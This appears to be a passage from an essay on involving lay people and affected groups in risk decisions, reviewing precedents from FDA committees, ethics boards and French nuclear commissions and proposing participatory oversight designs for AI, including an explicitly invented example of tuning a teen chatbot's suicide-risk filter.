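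A negotiation over American drinking water in 1992 and 1993 went back and forth in this way. Disinfectants such as chlorine kill microbes but leave by-products that may be harmful, so the Environmental Protection Agency invited the interested parties to help it set limits. Some wanted to consider disinfectants other than chlorine. To judge that option, the negotiators needed to know how dirty the untreated water was in different regions, but their technical advisers had little information about it. The negotiators therefore proposed a provisional limit and a rule requiring large water systems to collect the missing data, and agreed to reconsider the limit a few years later.

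Risk analysis that leaves out people's concerns can fail to convince them, as happened with several studies of a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio. According to the National Academies, neighbours worried, among other things, that the definitive study would come only after test burns, when investors had spent so much that the government could no longer refuse permission. Outsiders have a similar reason for suspicion when an AI developer tests a finished model a week before its launch.

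The committee's reasons for wide participation include versions of the knowledge and legitimacy arguments. It also gives the practical reason that people may trust a decision more and fight it less if they took part in it. That may be true, but a company that cares only about this benefit has a reason to consult people for show.

No company could hold a public discussion every time it adjusts a filter. For routine decisions, the committee recommends deliberating once about a standard procedure, then using it repeatedly and reviewing it periodically. But the evidence for the whole approach is thin. The National Academies concede that many of their examples were never carefully evaluated and that nobody has clearly defined success.

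### Lay members of research ethics boards

Research ethics boards decide whether studies on human volunteers may go ahead, and many countries require them to include at least one lay, community or non-scientific member. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies of who sits on these boards and what they know.

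Most lay members concentrated on the consent form, which tells volunteers what they are agreeing to, and relied heavily on the scientists for the rest. This division of labour is partly sensible, because a lay reader may be better than a specialist at noticing that an ordinary person wouldn't understand the form. But several studies found that scientists dominated the discussion, so some lay members may have had other concerns they didn't raise.

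Members' confidence seems to depend on why the board chose them. Non-scientists on ethics boards tended to think they lacked expertise, while members of community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities. Experiences also differ between institutions. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that 28 non-scientists on boards at the National Institutes of Health felt that others listened to them, whereas non-scientists at academic health centres felt ill prepared and not respected.

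A "community member" doesn't necessarily have a lay perspective. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining a hospital's board to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist.

None of this shows how often lay members change a board's decision, and Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence about which mix of members works best. *Enhancing patient and public contribution in health outcome selection* gives a small example of lay influence from committees that write clinical guidelines. A patient called Richard was mostly silent until the chair asked him whether to review the evidence on self-management. The professionals were divided, and his answer helped them settle the question.

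### Patients and consumers on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on whether to approve some drugs. By law, these committees include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives. A consumer representative may have some technical knowledge. Suzanne Robotti, who has been one since 2017, describes the position in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *FDA Advisory Boards vote on approving new drugs* as a job for a generalist who can evaluate clinical trials.

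It is hard to tell whether the non-expert representatives on FDA advisory committees change outcomes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the FDA usually followed its committees' recommendations between 2010 and 2021, but it didn't separate the effect of non-expert members. One or two members' votes could matter, since at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous.

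Committees that judge medical devices offer some indirect evidence. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, studied 49 meetings. Members who were neither physicians nor statisticians, such as engineers and ethicists, spoke less than physicians but had more than twice the odds of voting against approval. Because these members were specialists, the result supports mixing different kinds of expert but is only weak evidence about lay members. Patients spoke at the public hearings, but voting members asked them questions in only two of the 49 meetings.

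Patients have had more visible influence outside the committees. During the AIDS epidemic, activists and doctors persuaded the FDA to speed up some of its drug-testing procedures. In November 2020, a committee questioned whether the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. Patient groups then met the agency's leaders. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* quotes a senior FDA official, Peter Stein, as saying afterwards that patients were "willing to accept some uncertainty" for a drug that might help. The FDA later approved aducanumab. Patients are well placed to say how much uncertainty they would accept, but their willingness to take a drug isn't evidence that it works.

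Representatives can also depend on the industry they help judge. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 drug committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review, and representatives often didn't disclose these ties at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties affected votes.

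The people who volunteer to speak are not typical either. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* reports that 82% of public speakers supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict of interest. An interview in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) suggests that such hearings lack patients who think the side effects weren't worth the chance of a small benefit. An AI developer that consulted only enthusiastic users, or charities it funds, would have the same problem.

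### Neighbours of French nuclear sites

In France, people who live near nuclear sites have a permanent forum, the local information commission, which gained legal status under a 2006 law on nuclear transparency. Elected officials hold at least half the seats, and the other members include environmental groups, trade unions and people with relevant expertise. A commission can question the site's operator and pay for its own expert studies and environmental measurements.

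The commissions only advise, while the nuclear regulator and the government decide whether a plant may run. Their effect on safety is also difficult to isolate, because the regulator inspects the same plants. But their power to commission studies addresses a weakness of many citizen panels, whose members can ask good questions but have to accept whatever evidence the developer already has.

### Mapping a system together

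In their August 2026 study of a Dutch city's welfare program, de Troya and colleagues tried a method of combining expert and lay judgements called participatory system mapping. People with different roles draw how a system works, who controls it and where complaints go.

The researchers began with a map of the information in the city's public register. Six participants each got a large printed copy and 11 questions. They spent 40 minutes adding whatever was missing, then compared notes with others in their workshop. City staff added the politicians who approve such programs. Civil society staff asked when the city had last assessed the program's risks and whether the assessment covered the current version.

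The researchers merged the six maps and used them in a standard safety analysis, in which they named the losses to prevent, mapped the controls, looked for unsafe actions and traced how each could lead to a loss. In one scenario, a citizen's records are out of date, so the program wrongly recommends refusing a benefit. The caseworker approves the refusal because the program is only supposed to apply the law. The citizen complains, but if the city treats each complaint separately, nobody notices that others have had the same problem.

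The city's own risk assessment made this scenario harder to dismiss. When asked how it measured the program's errors, the city had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The public register mentioned the assessment but didn't include this answer.

The ombudsmen's staff contributed least to the maps. One said that their work was about "the human interest" and that mapping systems was a completely different way of thinking. No developer took part, and the researchers did the final analysis. The study is good evidence that outsiders can improve the questions in a safety analysis, but it doesn't show that mapping prevents wrongful refusals, because its scenarios are hypothetical.

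### Four designs for AI

These precedents suggest several ways to divide the work of judging an AI developer.

| Design | Who supplies the information | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen panel sets the acceptable level of risk, and auditors test against it | Auditors, using the developer's systems and records | The panel sets the limit, and the auditors decide whether the developer meets it |
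| User reports above a threshold trigger an expert inquiry | Users, plus the developer's count of conversations | A regulator sets the threshold, and the experts decide whether there is a fault |
| Deployers buy only audited models | Auditors | Each deployer |
| Representatives of affected groups sit on a review body | The developer, specialists and the representatives | The review body, or the organisation it advises |

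A panel might set a limit that covers only what auditors can count. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as specified, because the danger comes from how the parts and people interact. A filter could meet the panel's limit and still send its alerts to a team that doesn't work at night. The panel should therefore see the first results and be able to change the limit or ask for another test.

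User reports can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but they miss harms that users don't recognise or can't easily report. A regulator would therefore also need to inspect some developers at random. It could open an inquiry when the number of reports per million conversations passes a threshold, because a threshold based on total reports would catch the most popular chatbots first, however safe they were. It could also open an inquiry after a single credible report of a death.

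If buyers require an audit before purchasing a model, developers have a commercial reason to accept one even where no law requires it. But buyers may not want to pay for checks on harm to strangers, and a small buyer can't insist on an audit. Developers could also choose a lenient auditor. Buyers could reduce these problems by agreeing on one standard and refusing any model that hasn't met it.

A lay representative on a review body may be outvoted, ignored or dependent on the developer's money. Giving lay representatives several seats and a budget for independent advice would help, as would disclosure of their funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* describes an FDA committee made up entirely of patients, carers and their representatives, so scientists can't outvote them. But a developer could still use a review body mainly to look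 legitimate. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* describes the FDA as using its committees partly for this purpose while keeping the final say.

### A hypothetical companion chatbot for teenagers

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that talks to teenagers as a friend would. This example and its figures are invented. A filter scores each message for signs that the writer is thinking about suicide. If the score passes a threshold, the chatbot stops the conversation and shows a helpline number. The filter misses some teenagers in crisis and blocks others who are quoting a song or complaining about homework.

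Before anyone tests the filter, the company asks teenagers, parents and clinicians what the tests should measure. The clinicians want to know how many crisis messages it misses. The teenagers say that a block feels like a punishment, and want the tests to cover what people do after being blocked. The parents ask whether anyone would tell them.

Independent testers then measure the two error rates, using messages from which the company has removed names. Two clinicians label each message without seeing its score, and teenagers explain the slang. The testers can easily find wrongful blocks by checking a sample of blocked messages, but missed crises are harder to find. If one message in 1,000 comes from a teenager in crisis, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten such messages. The testers therefore sample more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold, and correct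 for this when they calculate the rate.

They estimate these results for every million messages, of which 1,000 are crisis messages:

| Threshold | Crisis messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 200 (20%) | 2,997 (0.3%) |
| Current | 100 (10%) | 9,990 (1%) |
| Strict | 40 (4%) | 29,970 (3%) |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the current one blocks about 70 more harmless messages for each extra crisis message caught, and moving from the current threshold to the strict one blocks 333. The testers can calculate these ratios, but their measurements don't show whether catching one more crisis message justifies blocking that many harmless ones.

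The parents rate the strict threshold 9 out of 10, the clinicians 8, the company 4 and the teenagers 3. The average is 6, which matches no group's rating. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that averages can hide disagreement between groups with a legitimate stake. They would keep the different positions visible and pass unresolved cases to someone accountable.

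Part of the disagreement is about facts. The teenagers think frequent blocks will drive people away, and the parents doubt it. After an ethics review, the testers run a short trial and find that teenagers who get two wrongful blocks in a week are twice as likely to stop using the chatbot. The trial doesn't show whether they switched to a less safe chatbot, but the parents accept that blocking has a downside.

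The clinicians then suggest an untested option. The chatbot would stop only when a message's score passes the lenient threshold. If the score falls between the lenient and strict thresholds, it would keep talking, ask directly whether the teenager is thinking about suicide, and show the helpline number. For every million messages, it would stop for 800 crisis messages and 2,997 harmless ones, ask the question after another 160 crisis messages and 26,973 harmless ones, and miss 40 crisis messages. All four groups agree to try this, as long as the testers check whether teenagers in crisis respond to the question.

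The groups can't agree on whether to tell parents when the chatbot stops a conversation. The parents want a message every time. The teenagers say they would then stop confiding in it, and the clinicians add that some teenagers aren't safe at home. The teenagers and clinicians would prefer a trained person to read each stopped conversation and contact parents only in an emergency. If the chatbot receives a million messages a day and each review takes five minutes, the reviews would take about 40 people working eight hours a day. The company objects to the cost.

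More testing won't settle this dispute. Before the tests began, the company agreed to leave such disputes to a review board of three teenagers, three parents and three clinicians. Company staff advise the board on cost and feasibility but have no vote. The board chooses the trained reviewers by six votes to three, publishes the parents' objections and agrees to revisit the question in six months, or sooner if user reports pass a set level.

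The company could still break its promise unless a law or contract required it to follow the board's decision. A school that pays for the chatbot could include that requirement in its contract. The board may also be missing the teenagers who matter most, because those who confide in a chatbot late at night may not volunteer for a committee. The board could ask a helpline charity what callers say about the chatbot, as long as the company doesn't fund the charity.
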